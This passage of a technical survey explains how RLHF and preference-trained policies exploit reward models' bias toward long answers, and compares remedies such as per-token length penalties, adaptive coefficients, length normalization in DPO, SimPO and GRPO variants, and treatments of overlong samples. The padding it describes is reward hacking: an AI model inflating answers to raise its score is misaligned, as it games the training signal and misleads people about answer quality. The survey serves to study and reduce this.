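R-DPO was tested on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and human-ranked summaries of Reddit posts. In both datasets, the chosen answers averaged only three or four tokens longer than the rejected ones, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. R-DPO kept lengths much closer to the SFT model's. At the same β, its win rates did not differ significantly from ordinary DPO's.

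The advantage was clearer against ordinary DPO runs that achieved similar lengths through a high β of 0.5. R-DPO runs with a lower β won more often, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, and drifted further from the SFT model. A high β restricts every kind of change to the policy, including changes that the length penalty would allow.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* later tested the method on two 8B Llama models and found smaller effects on length. The average Arena-Hard answer shortened from 437 to 407 tokens for one model and from 701 to 691 for the other. Both win rates against the starting model rose by two to three percentage points.

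R-DPO and reinforcement learning with a per-token penalty share the same optimum in theory, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that R-DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and may not reach it. The loss directly constrains the policy only on answers in that dataset, so the probability that the policy writes a 300-token answer unlike any in the data depends on how the network generalizes.

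Park and colleagues found signs of this gap. They measured the reward implied by the trained policy, β · log(policy/SFT), and compared it with length. On the dataset's answers, the two had little or no correlation, and a strong penalty made the correlation negative. On answers sampled from the trained policies, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implied reward, even with the penalty. Part of this may come from the measure itself, because each token a policy samples adds a non-negative amount to the log-ratio on average, so longer samples tend to have higher implied rewards. Still, removing the correlation on the training pairs did not remove it from the answers the policy wrote.

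### One price for every prompt and every length

These linear penalties all assume that reward rises linearly with length, at the same slope for every prompt. Zhao and colleagues' curves climb and then flatten, so a linear penalty can correct too little at some lengths and too much at others. Suppose the bias adds 0.3 points over the first 200 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.001 per token removes only 0.2 of those points from a 200-token answer and exactly cancels the bias at 300 tokens. At 600 tokens it subtracts 0.6 points, twice the bias, so a long answer has to be better than a short one to get the same score.

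A fixed per-token penalty doesn't depend on how useful the tokens are. A remark about altitude in a cooking answer incurs the same penalty for a cook in La Paz, who needs it, as for one in Rotterdam. The penalized reward favours keeping the remark for the cook in La Paz only if it raises the reward model's score by more than the penalty.

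## Choosing the penalty coefficient

Developers can rarely copy a penalty coefficient from someone else's experiment, because its effect depends on β, the scale of the reward model's scores and how much answer lengths vary. If a reward model adds 0.002 points per extra token, a penalty of 0.002 per token cancels the whole increase. If the same model's scores are multiplied by ten, that penalty cancels only a tenth of it.

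The effect of a given α also depends on the optimization method. In best-of-N, or when a reward model labels pairs for DPO, the penalty has an effect only if it reverses a ranking, which happens when the longer answer's lead in reward is smaller than α times the difference in length. In PPO and GRPO, a penalty too small to reverse any ranking can still change the advantages.

The same penalty coefficient can have very different effects depending on the kind of reward. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, applied the multiplicative penalty from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* to stored groups of responses, always with the same coefficient. With graded reward scores, the penalty flipped the sign of 11.73% of the advantages, so training would have discouraged responses that it should have encouraged, or the reverse. When they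 converted the same scores to pass or fail in four different ways, the penalty flipped an average of 0.30%. Graded scores produce many near-ties, in which a small length term can determine the sign.

### The break-even price

A natural starting point is the price at which extra length stops paying for itself:

α = (average reward after training − average reward before) / (average length after − average length before)

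In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT run, PPO raised the average reward from −0.45 to 0.25 while answers grew from 100 tokens to 230, a gain of about 0.005 points per added token. With a per-token penalty of that size, the trained policy and the SFT model have the same average penalized reward. The table repeats the calculation for the other two datasets. Its last row counts only the share of the gain that came with longer answers, according to the earlier bucket analysis.

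| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gained | 0.70 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Tokens added | 130 | 54 | 35 |
| Break-even α | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| Break-even α, length-related gain only | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.023 |

(The gains differ a little from those in the bucket analysis, which were 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94. Using those instead would give 0.006, 0.016 and 0.027 in the third row.)

The three values differ sixfold even though the base model, algorithm and β were the same. They are also only first guesses. The plain calculation attributes PPO's entire reward gain to length, which more than doubles the coefficient on Stack. The corrected version still counts as length bias any extra reward that longer answers earned through useful content.

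An average also doesn't show how the reward gain per token changes with length. On RLCD, Singhal and colleagues' penalized run reached a reward of 5.20 with 72-token answers, compared with 4.4 at 59 tokens for the SFT model and 5.50 at 94 tokens for ordinary PPO. The first 13 additional tokens therefore came with about 0.06 points each and the next 22 with about 0.014. A penalty of 0.031 per token falls between these two rates, so it would give the 72-token policy a higher penalized reward than either of the others. This means a break-even penalty doesn't necessarily push answers back to their original length. However, 72 tokens may not be the right length, since the judges preferred that policy to ordinary PPO in only 44% of comparisons.

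Finally, the calculation compares two policies, while the optimizer compares answers to the same prompt. A better estimate, which doesn't require a training run, comes from sampling several answers per prompt from the SFT model and fitting a line within prompts:

slope = Σ (len − prompt's mean len) · (r − prompt's mean r) / Σ (len − prompt's mean len)²

This slope also depends on which answers are used to estimate it. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that was a curved function of one feature and estimated the slope from samples with different averages of that feature. The estimate was 1.0 in one sample and −1.4 in another, although the reward function was the same. A slope measured at the start of training can therefore become badly out of date as the length of the policy's answers changes.

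### One value on many reward models

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) takes the coefficient of 0.001 per character from *RLHF Workflow* and applies it to dozens of reward models without adjusting it, as a baseline for the paper's own method.

The length penalty was a good baseline. On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 answer pairs in which the better answer is known, it notably improved the accuracy of 33 ordinary reward models taken together. Huang and colleagues also used eight reward models to rank the 184 language models on AlpacaEval and compared the rankings with those of GPT-4 and human voters. The penalty helped in most cases, but it made the rankings from internlm2-7b-reward worse and did not improve those from Eurus-RM-7b.

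The penalty also did little for Eurus on a second measure. Huang and colleagues asked the same language models for normal, concise and detailed answers and computed how much the win rate varied between the three. With the penalty, the variation was 37.8% for Eurus and between 12.1% and 23.4% for the other seven reward models. It was second lowest for internlm2-7b-reward, at 13.6%, so a developer who looked only at this measure would have missed that the penalty harmed that model's rankings.

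Huang and colleagues' first explanation is reward scale. The implied reward of a DPO-trained model is the extreme case, because it is a log-ratio whose values are often large. If the rewards of two answers differ by 20 points, penalizing a 600-character difference in length changes that margin by only 0.6, or 3%. The penalty had no effect on most of the 46 DPO-based rewards they tested.

The second explanation is the gap in length between the answers under comparison. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with under 40% of AlpacaEval pairs. A 600-character gap lowers the longer answer's score by 0.6 points relative to the shorter one, which under the Bradley-Terry model reduces its odds of winning by 45%. A 2,000-character gap lowers it by two points and reduces the odds by 86%. The penalty is therefore much harsher on AlpacaEval, where it also worked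 less well. When both answers came from the same language model, about 80% of pairs differed by less than 600 characters. Reinforcement learning compares answers of this kind, so a coefficient that looks right for ranking different models may be too weak in training.

Using the same coefficient for every reward model also left much of the length preference in place. The average absolute rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. The penalty reversed no verdicts for some models with a strong preference for long answers, while others came to prefer short answers.

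### Tying the penalty to observed spreads

Singhal and colleagues' coefficient, σ/N, grows in step with the reward's scale, but the reference length N remains a manual choice and the formula ignores how much lengths vary. A more portable version would be

α = k · s_r / s_len

where s_r and s_len are the within-prompt standard deviations of reward and length. With k = 0.2, an answer one standard deviation longer than average loses a fifth of a standard deviation of reward. Developers still have to choose k, but it has no units, so values from different setups are easier to compare.

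Weng and colleagues give a bonus to shorter answers among those with above-average quality, and recompute its strength for every group of responses. The bonus grows with the overall spread of rewards in the group and shrinks when the good answers already differ clearly in quality. A fixed-strength version preserved substantially less of the quality gain, although neither version ever flipped the sign of an advantage.

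If a penalty starts at a threshold, that threshold can be based on the distribution of lengths. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) trains a model to write search queries for a mathematics library. In real use, 90% of people's queries were at most 37 tokens long and 95% were at most 45. For coding agents, the figures were 28 and 34. The penalty therefore starts at 40 tokens and reaches its maximum of 0.15 at 50. The main reward has a unit scale, so length cannot outweigh a large difference in it. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) also caps its penalty, at 0.25 in one domain and 0.40 in the other, and penalizes answers more for being too short than for being too long.

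### Sweeping values

The most reliable method is to train with several coefficients and plot quality against length. *ODIN* also used a grid search for its comparisons. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* used a multiplicative penalty and found that a coefficient of 1.0 made responses much shorter, but performance improved little over the base model. As the coefficient fell, length grew smoothly, while performance rose and then levelled off. The paper used 0.33, near where performance began to level off.

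The best penalty strength varies between models and tasks. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) varied the strength of several length controls on mathematics and programming problems, and concluded that the best strength also depends on the method. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens when trained without a penalty. On the harder AIME 2025, the same model's accuracy kept rising with length across the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5%. For Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty did as well as the best penalty or slightly better.

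Sweeps take a lot of compute, since the slowest run in each of these settings took at least 576 GPU-hours. A single run can also be misleading. One penalized configuration failed partway through training, then finished normally when Nohara and colleagues restarted it with the same settings.

The benchmark used to tune α matters as much as the values tried. Always picking the shorter answer scores 60% on RewardBench and 90% on its hardest chat subset. Huang and colleagues varied the strength of their length correction and got the best RewardBench score at 1.4 times the strength that removed the correlation between reward and length. A developer who tuned α on RewardBench would partly be fitting it to the benchmark's bias toward short answers.

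Weng and colleagues plot sweeps in a way that makes different methods comparable. One axis shows how much shorter the answers are than after training on quality alone. The other shows how much of that training's quality gain remains. On Qwen3-4B, the penalty from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* kept 75.5% of the gain when it shortened answers by 32.9%. Comparing methods at similar compression avoids favoring one just because its coefficient was milder.

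### Letting a length target set the coefficient

Developers who know how long answers should be on average can let training find α. They state the problem as a constraint: maximize the expected reward, subject to an average length of at most B tokens. The standard approach, from constrained reinforcement learning, updates two things in turn. The policy trains on the penalized reward with α held fixed. Then α changes according to how far the latest batch was from the budget:

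α ← α + η · (average length / B − 1), with α never below zero

Here η is a step size, and α is the penalty for an answer that exceeds the budget by B tokens, so each excess token lowers the reward by α/B. With B = 1,000, an average length of 1,500 tokens and η = 0.01, α rises by 0.005 per step. It falls when the average drops below 1,000.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) had already used such self-adjusting coefficients to weight several reward models against each other in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method and found that bounding the coefficients with a smooth function (tanh) made them respond too slowly, so they stayed high long after the policy met the constraint. Clipping them at fixed limits avoided this.

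In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to the length of reasoning. Their reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the penalty applies only to tokens beyond the target. They compared an adaptive α with a constant α set to the adaptive version's starting value. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with average token counts in brackets.

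| Model and target length | Before training | Constant α | Adaptive α |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4,000 | 33.1% (15,727) | 31.5% (6,635) | 33.9% (5,873) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, 12,000 | 75.5% (19,553) | 73.5% (15,953) | 74.6% (14,428) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, 8,000 | 75.5% (19,553) | 69.9% (12,072) | 70.1% (12,042) |

The adaptive version was both shorter and more accurate in the first two rows, and the two versions tied in the third. On two general-knowledge benchmarks, the constant version of the 12,000-token model scored slightly higher, 71.2% against 70.4%. Li and colleagues tried only one constant per setting, so the results show that adapting α beats leaving it at an initial guess, but not that it beats a well-chosen constant.

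In the 4,000-token run, α rose until about step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. Training answers shrank from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, half the target. They stayed there even with the penalty nearly gone, because a reward for correctness favors longer answers only if they are right more often. A target of this kind therefore works as an upper limit, and only for the training problems, since answers to the test problems averaged 5,873 tokens.

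*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same update but caps α. With a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, a high α can make a long correct answer score below a short wrong one. Capping α at B/(L_max − B), where B is the length budget and L_max is the maximum length, prevents this. With a budget of 1,500 and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 0.6. At that value, a correct answer of maximum length loses its entire reward, and any shorter one keeps at least part of it.

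With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the method cut DeepScaleR-1.5B's answers from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, and average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. A method with a fixed coefficient reached 47.2% with 3,277 tokens. With the budget lowered to 1,000 tokens and no other settings changed, the first method reached 47.1% with 1,643 tokens. Varying its step size between 0.001 and 0.01 made little difference.

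The form of the penalty mattered much more. When Liu and colleagues also rewarded answers for being under budget, as a plain per-token penalty does, answer length collapsed early in training and the reward dropped sharply. The run partly recovered and finished at 47.4% accuracy with 3,281 tokens per answer, while the version that penalized only excess tokens reached 48.3% with 2,119. Both runs had a budget of 1,500 tokens.

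Other methods adapt α to something besides average length. *SmartThinker* (2026) recomputes it for each GRPO group so that no correct answer gets a negative advantage. If the length term is zero for wrong answers and zero or negative for correct ones, this requires

α ≤ share of wrong answers / (mean length term − lowest length term)

The coefficient α can be at most 0.09 when one answer in 16 is wrong, the mean is −0.3 and the lowest value is −1. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains a model to judge code, switches its penalty on and off in phases. Keeping the penalty on throughout cut the median response from 17,200 tokens to 12,900 but lowered the success rate from 62.3% to 59.1%.

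Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. Liu and colleagues leave dialogue and summarization to future work. A suitable response to a chat prompt can be anything from one word to several pages long, so a single average budget is harder to justify. The ceiling on α also has no direct equivalent when a reward model's scores are unbounded.

### A tuning procedure

The following procedure is for a per-token penalty on a learned reward. It puts the cheap measurements first.

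1. **Check that a penalty is needed.** Sample 8 to 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the SFT model, score them, and compute the within-prompt slope. Stop here if it is zero or negative, as it may be for newer reward models that already dislike padding.
2. **Set a starting value.** Use the slope as α₀. If an unpenalized training run exists, compute the break-even price as well and take the smaller of the two. Record the tokenizer, β and the within-prompt spreads of reward and length along with it.
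3. **Test it on the stored samples.** Apply 0, α₀/4, α₀/2, α₀ and 2α₀, and measure the average length of the top-scoring answers and the share of rankings that change. For GRPO, also count the advantages that change sign. Read some of the reversed pairs, and drop any value that often puts a worse answer first.
4. **Train briefly with the remaining values, including zero.** Use at least two random seeds. Track length, the reward before the penalty, KL divergence and the share of answers that hit the length limit. End a run early if the unpenalized reward stops rising from the start, or if answers become much shorter than the SFT model's.
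5. **Plot quality against length.** Measure quality with a length-controlled win rate, plus accuracy on questions with checkable answers. Choose the largest α whose quality is within sampling error of the best run. On 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of almost two points, so stop refining once neighbouring values differ by less than that.
6. **Measure again on the trained policy.** Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set can't distinguish a successful correction from an excessive one, and recommend checking the outputs of at least two optimized policies for changes in confidence and sycophancy as well as length. If the within-prompt slope of the penalized reward is still clearly positive and the answers are still padded, return to step 3 with the new samples. If quality has fallen or another bias has grown, lower α. Stop when another round changes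 neither length nor quality by more than the difference between seeds.

A developer with a firm length budget can replace the sweep in step 4 with an adaptive α that penalizes only the tokens over the budget, and then try two or three budgets. Any change to the reward model, β, the reward normalization or the mix of prompts requires starting again from step 1.

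## Four operations called normalization

Papers use "length normalization" and "reward normalization" for several different calculations. The table lists the four most common. Here r is the reward, len is the number of tokens in the response and A is the advantage.

| Operation | Formula | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per token | r / len | Favours short answers if rewards are positive and long ones if they are negative |
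| Average log-probability in preference training | (β / len) · log-probability or log-ratio | Stops the implicit reward from growing with the number of tokens |
| Per-response averaging of the loss | A / len as the weight of each token | Weakens the update per token on long answers, good or bad |
| Standardization | (r − μ) / σ | None directly |

### Dividing the reward by length

Dividing the reward by the number of tokens seems like a natural way to stop a policy from raising its reward through padding. If a 100-token answer scores 4 and a 200-token answer scores 6, the short answer gets 0.04 per token and the long one 0.03, so the short one ranks higher.

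Subtracting 10 from both scores makes them −6 and −4, or −0.06 and −0.02 per token, so the long answer now wins. The answers are the same, and their scores still differ by 2. Subtracting exactly 2 makes the per-token scores tie, and subtracting anything more makes the long answer win.

This matters because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. A constant added to every score for a prompt normally cancels, but it doesn't after division:

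(r + c) / len = r / len + c / len

The extra term c/len depends only on length. It favours short answers if c is positive and long ones if c is negative.

Reward models differ widely in their zero points. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the SFT model's answers scored −0.45 on average on WebGPT, 0.05 on Stack and 4.4 on RLCD. Dividing the reward by length would therefore have encouraged padding in a typical WebGPT answer and strongly discouraged it on RLCD. Ordinary PPO raised the WebGPT average to 0.25, so the incentive for a typical WebGPT answer could have reversed during training.

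Dividing by length causes problems even when rewards are positive. An extra token raises r/len only if it adds more than the answer's current reward per token. A 100-token answer that scores 4 must gain more than 0.04 points from each new token, while one that scores 8 must gain more than 0.08, so the division discourages further detail more in better answers. If the answer scores −4, each new token can lower the score by 0.03 and still raise r/len.

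Subtracting the average score for the prompt before dividing by length would make zero the score of an average answer. But every below-average answer would then have a negative score, and padding the answer would raise that score toward zero. GRPO's usual loss has a similar problem.

### Averaging log-probabilities in preference training

DPO and related methods compute an implicit reward from the probabilities the policy assigns to the tokens of a response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are all zero or negative, so longer responses usually have lower totals.

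Suppose the policy gives every token a log-probability of −0.5, which is a probability of 61%. A 100-token answer then totals −50 and a 200-token answer −100. If people preferred the long answer, a loss based on these totals has to close a gap of 50 before that answer gets the higher reward. With the short answer unchanged, the long one's average must rise above −0.25 per token, or a probability of 78%. If people preferred the short answer, its total is already much higher, so the policy learns almost nothing from the pair. The averages are both −0.5, so a loss based on them starts with equal rewards whichever answer people preferred.

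Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average as the reward:

r(x, y) = (β / len(y)) · log policy(y | x)

There is no SFT model in this formula, and β only sets the scale of the reward instead of the strength of a KL penalty. The loss also requires the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by a margin γ:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − γ)

In ordinary DPO, length enters more gradually. Its reward is β · log(policy/SFT), which is zero for every answer at the start of training. The log-ratio is still a sum, however. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the log-ratio is 1 for a 100-token answer and 2 for a 200-token answer. Longer answers also contribute more terms to the gradient. Length-normalized DPO divides the log-ratio by length, which makes it 0.01 for both answers:

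r(x, y) = (β / len(y)) · log(policy(y | x) / SFT(y | x))

Dividing the log-ratio by answer length changes what β means. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, settled on length-normalized DPO, and *Limite 1B* (2026) uses it with β = 5, while Meng and colleagues searched values from 0.01 to 0.1 for ordinary DPO. These settings are closer than they look, because with β = 5 the coefficient on the total log-ratio is 0.05 for a 100-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token one.

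Meng and colleagues tested normalization by adding it to DPO and removing it from SimPO. They trained two versions of Mistral-7B, one from a base model they fine-tuned themselves and one from a released instruction-tuned model. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. R-DPO is DPO with a per-token penalty.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
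| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| R-DPO | 17.4% | 27.3% |
| Length-normalized DPO | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |

SimPO depended heavily on dividing by length. Without it, the models wrote long, repetitive passages, and the rank correlation between length and average log-probability rose from 0.34 to 0.82. The correlation was 0.59 for DPO, which gets some implicit normalization from the SFT model. Excess length was not the only problem. On AlpacaEval, Mistral-Instruct's win rate fell by 13 points without normalization, even though its answers were 6% shorter.

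*AlphaDPO* (2024) found a milder effect. SimPO without length normalization had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in three of four settings (42.4% against 40.2%, 30.5% against 20.3%, and 71.2% against 70.2%) and a lower one in the fourth (49.2% against 51.1%). So SimPO doesn't always need length normalization to beat DPO, though normalization may still have helped in those three settings.

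For DPO, the value of normalization seems to depend on the data. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference between their Mistral-Base and Mistral-Instruct results to a strong length bias in the Mistral-Base preference pairs, whereas the chosen and rejected answers for Mistral-Instruct had similar lengths. With little length bias to correct in Mistral-Instruct, normalization may only have changed how strongly different pairs influenced training.

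The results of length-normalized DPO also depend on β. *Tulu 3* compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO on an early version of its model, and only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting checkpoint. Its best average score was 57.3, against 52.9 for SimPO. But in runs that differed only in β, length-normalized DPO scored 46.8 at β = 2, 53.4 at β = 5 and 55.7 at β = 15. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding length normalization to its own variant of DPO significantly lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores on two chat benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the division by length, which effectively lowers β and makes training maximize the average reward per token instead of the total.

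Averaging also doesn't guarantee short answers. If every token's log-probability rises by 0.01, a 100-token answer becomes e^1, or 2.7, times as likely as before, and a 200-token answer e^2, or 7.4, times as likely. The normalized DPO reward is the same for both, so the loss doesn't discourage this shift towards the longer answer. SimPO has no length penalty, and its AlpacaEval answers were longer than DPO's in three of Meng and colleagues' four main settings, by up to 26%. As evidence that SimPO barely exploits length, they cite length-controlled win rates above the raw ones, which they found in three settings but not on Mistral-Instruct, where the raw rate was higher, at 34.8%.

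*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) uses "normalization" in another sense. The method penalizes changes in the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers, because DPO can make both less likely, shifting probability to answers that nobody compared. This version of DPO also averages log-probabilities, so its gains over ordinary DPO come from both changes.

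### Dividing each response's loss by its length

GRPO gives all tokens in a response the same advantage. Its usual loss averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group. Leaving aside the limits on the size of an update, each token in response i has a weight proportional to

A_i / len_i

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dividing each answer's loss by its length in tokens biases training. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, the weight per token is −0.01 at 100 tokens and −0.001 at 1,000, so the policy drifts towards long wrong answers. Among correct answers it favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger positive weight. With a learned reward model, the bias is towards short answers among those that score above average and long answers among those that score below average.

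These two tendencies can cancel. If a group has one correct and one wrong answer at each of the two lengths, the weights are +0.01 and −0.01 at 100 tokens and +0.001 and −0.001 at 1,000. Unless the policy can predict which of its answers will be wrong, the net push toward shorter or longer answers is small.

*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard questions favor longer answers because most sampled answers are wrong. But the number of wrong answers can't produce this effect alone, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. With 4 correct answers out of 16, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the totals are +6.9 and −6.9. The effect also depends on how long the correct and wrong answers are.

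Some experimental evidence supports the concern about wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared filtered supervised fine-tuning on only correct answers with a version that also used incorrect answers, in a way that resembles GRPO. The model trained with the second version wrote longer outputs.

Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a fix called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), which divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the response's length. With a constant of 1,000, each token in both wrong answers has a weight of −0.001. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation.

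The paper that introduced Dr. GRPO compares it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and no KL penalty. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. After the reward gains slowed, answers kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar. A run on a 3B Llama model showed the same pattern in length. The paper shows these comparisons only as curves, without figures for the reduction. Because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

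Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where dividing by length does no harm because every sequence has the same length. One of the five was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used in 2023. If their version of TRL had the same loss, the algorithm itself may have affected answer lengths in their PPO runs, including those with the length-only reward.

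DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight before the advantage is applied. *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses this version to train a model that chooses between brief and long reasoning. GRPO's usual averaging would give tokens in the long mode weaker updates, which would hinder learning in the mode that handles the hardest problems.

Later papers question how much the division matters in GRPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its experiments comparing training on correct and on wrong answers with the Dr. GRPO variant, and found the same performance trends. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the bias has little effect in GRPO because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. They find a much larger effect in GSPO,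 a variant that limits update size for whole responses instead of single tokens. In practice, this limit removes more wrong answers than correct ones, so correct answers dominate and the division favours the short ones among them.

In otherwise identical runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. But GSPO lengthened the same model's answers when the training set included harder mathematics problems. Dividing the loss by length can therefore lengthen or shorten answers, depending on which answers dominate the updates. Liu, Yin and colleagues cancel this division by multiplying each response's loss by its length. Compared with GSPO, their method raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by up to 2.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 6.9 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct.

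### Standardizing the reward

Standardization subtracts a running mean μ from each reward and divides by a running standard deviation σ, both estimated from recent batches:

r′ = (r − μ) / σ

With μ = 5 and σ = 2, the scores of 4 and 6 from the first example become −0.5 and +0.5. If the reward model's scores were all 10 points lower, μ would be −5 and the results would be the same. Standardization therefore avoids the offset problem of dividing by length.

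Standardizing rewards also leaves the length bias in place. For a fixed μ and σ, every answer goes through the same linear transformation, so the ranking and the correlation between reward and length don't change. If the reward model adds 0.002 points per token and σ is 2, the standardized reward adds 0.001. Differences in reward due to quality shrink by the same factor, so padding still raises the reward as much relative to quality.

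Dividing rewards by σ has the same effect as multiplying β by σ, so it changes the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty. A σ above 1 keeps the policy closer to the SFT model, and a σ below 1 lets it drift further, including in length. Standardization shortened answers in Singhal and colleagues' PPO runs, but this indirect effect could explain the shortening even if the reward's length bias was not reduced.

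Standardization also changes the effective size of a length penalty that developers subtract afterwards. With σ = 2, a penalty of 0.001 per token equals 0.002 in the reward model's original units.

GRPO standardizes rewards within each group of responses, so the scaling factor differs between prompts. When 8 of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and when 15 are correct it is 0.24. The same difference in reward therefore counts about twice as much on the easier prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias and removed the standard deviation in Dr. GRPO for this reason. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change how long and short answers rank within a group. Removing the length bias would require subtracting an average that varies with length.

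## Discarding or cutting off overlong samples

Normalization keeps every response in the update. Developers can also set a length limit and treat only the responses that exceed it differently. There are four common ways to do this:

- Replacing the response with another sample takes it out of the update and makes the substitute count twice. The policy gets no direct signal about the long response.
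- Masking sets the response's contribution to the loss to zero. The policy again gets no direct signal about it, but in GRPO its reward may still count towards the group's mean.
- A fixed low reward makes the response less likely, however good it is.
- Scoring the truncated text means cutting the response at the limit and rewarding what is left. The policy learns to write a good opening but not necessarily to finish.

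The last two often coincide when a program checks the answer, because a response cut off before its final answer gets no credit. They differ with a learned reward model, which can still give an unfinished response a high score.

### Eight responses under each treatment

Suppose a length-biased reward model scores eight responses to one prompt, A to H, and the limit is 200 tokens. G and H exceed the limit and have the highest scores. The table gives the GRPO advantages under each treatment, assuming that the random replacements for G and H are A and B, that the low reward is 0, and that the reward model gives the first 200 tokens of G and of H a score of 3 each.

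| Response | Tokens | Score | No limit | Replaced | Masked | Low reward | Truncated text scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 | −1.34 | −1.15 (twice) | −1.34 | −0.45 | −1.51 |
| B | 80 | 3 | +0.45 | +1.15 (twice) | +0.45 | +1.34 | +0.90 |
| C | 100 | 2 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −0.30 |
| D | 120 | 2 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −0.30 |
| E | 140 | 1 | −1.34 | −1.15 | −1.34 | −0.45 | −1.51 |
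| F | 160 | 3 | +0.45 | +1.15 | +0.45 | +1.34 | +0.90 |
| G | 240 | 4 | +1.34 | none | 0 | −1.34 | +0.90 |
| H | 300 | 4 | +1.34 | none | 0 | −1.34 | +0.90 |

Without a limit, G and H have the highest advantages, at +1.34 each. Giving them the low reward changes this to −1.34. Truncating them only reduces it to +0.90, so the policy still learns to write answers that begin like G and H and run up to the limit.

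Masking stops training from directly making G and H more likely, but their high scores still raise the group's mean. The other six advantages therefore sum to −2.7, and training makes the short answers less likely on balance. Some of the probability they lose can go to longer answers. Leaving G and H out of the mean and standard deviation avoids this. A and E then get −1.22, B and F get +1.22, and C and D get zero.

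The low reward for overlong samples needs to be chosen carefully when the reward model is learned. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) defines truncation as keeping the normal reward up to the length limit and giving a constant reward ρ beyond it, with ρ = 0. Zero works when a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns none. But with Singhal and colleagues' reward models, the average SFT answer scored well above zero on RLCD and below zero on WebGPT, so a reward of zero would be a harsh punishment on RLCD and a bonus on WebGPT.

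In the table, masking removed a push towards longer responses, but it has the opposite effect when overlong responses score badly. Suppose a program checks the answers, giving +1 to three correct responses and −1 to three wrong ones. Two more responses run out of tokens before reaching an answer and also get −1. The correct responses each have an advantage of +1.29, and the others −0.77. Masking the two unfinished responses removes a push against length.

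### Swapping out long answers in PPO

Singhal and colleagues replaced overlong outputs with others drawn at random from the same batch, so that no update would encourage the long ones. They set the thresholds 24 tokens above the reference lengths in their length penalty, at 124 tokens on WebGPT, 224 on Stack and 74 on RLCD.

On Stack and RLCD, the reward did not rise during training. On WebGPT, it rose from −0.45 to −0.13, well short of the 0.25 that ordinary PPO reached, and answers averaged 127 tokens instead of 230.

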